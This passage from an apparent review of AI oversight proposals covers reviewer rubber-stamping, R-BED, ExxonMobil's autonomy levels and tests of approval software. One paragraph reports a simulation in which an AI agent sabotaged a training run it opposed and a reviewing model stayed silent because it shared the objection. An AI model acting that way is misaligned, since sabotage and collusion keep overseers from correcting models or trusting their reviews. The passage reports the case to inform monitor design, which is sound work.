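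There is better evidence that a human check can fail even without overload. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. People checking AI output sometimes miss its errors and sometimes change correct answers into wrong ones. The meta-analysis doesn't isolate the effect of workload, but it shows that adding an approver won't necessarily improve a decision.

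R-BED treats a very short typical review time combined with almost no refusals as a warning sign of mechanical approval. To test for it, the organisation should slip known errors into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. It should also count how many correct recommendations they reject, since a reviewer who blocks everything is no more useful than one who approves everything. If reviewers have more work than they can handle, the problem goes to a higher authority. In Turner's proposal for government contracts, by contrast, a contract can proceed when the reviewers miss their deadline.

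More precise rules could reduce unnecessary referrals. Handing the work to another AI model is riskier. DeBardeleben describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. A second model reviewed the agent's work and did not report the sabotage, because it shared the objection. DeBardeleben recommends giving the reviewer different information and a different task from the system under review.

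### Which proposals people have tried

ADAS, R-BED and the cyber-weapon score all remain untested in practice. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues have at least built working software. In 60,000 synthetic cases, it approved nothing it should have stopped. When they removed its evidence requirements, it wrongly approved 29% of cases. But they generated the correct answers from the same kind of rules that the software enforces, so the test mostly shows that it follows those rules. On the 150 cases that people judged, its answers matched theirs 80% of the time, compared with 97% for a general-purpose language model.

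*Separating Capability from Permission* draws on more practical experience. ExxonMobil had used the underlying review process for two years, with risk questionnaires and trained advisers, before its staff added autonomy levels for AI agents. Reviewers first determine how much autonomy a system could technically handle, then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers must redesign the system. The staff applied the levels to a working data-engineering agent and allowed it less autonomy than it could handle. This evidence covers only one agent and comes from employees of the company that uses it.

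Srivastava has planned seven studies of R-BED but has run none. One would test whether teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost. Another would test whether the rules block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that experts would allow.
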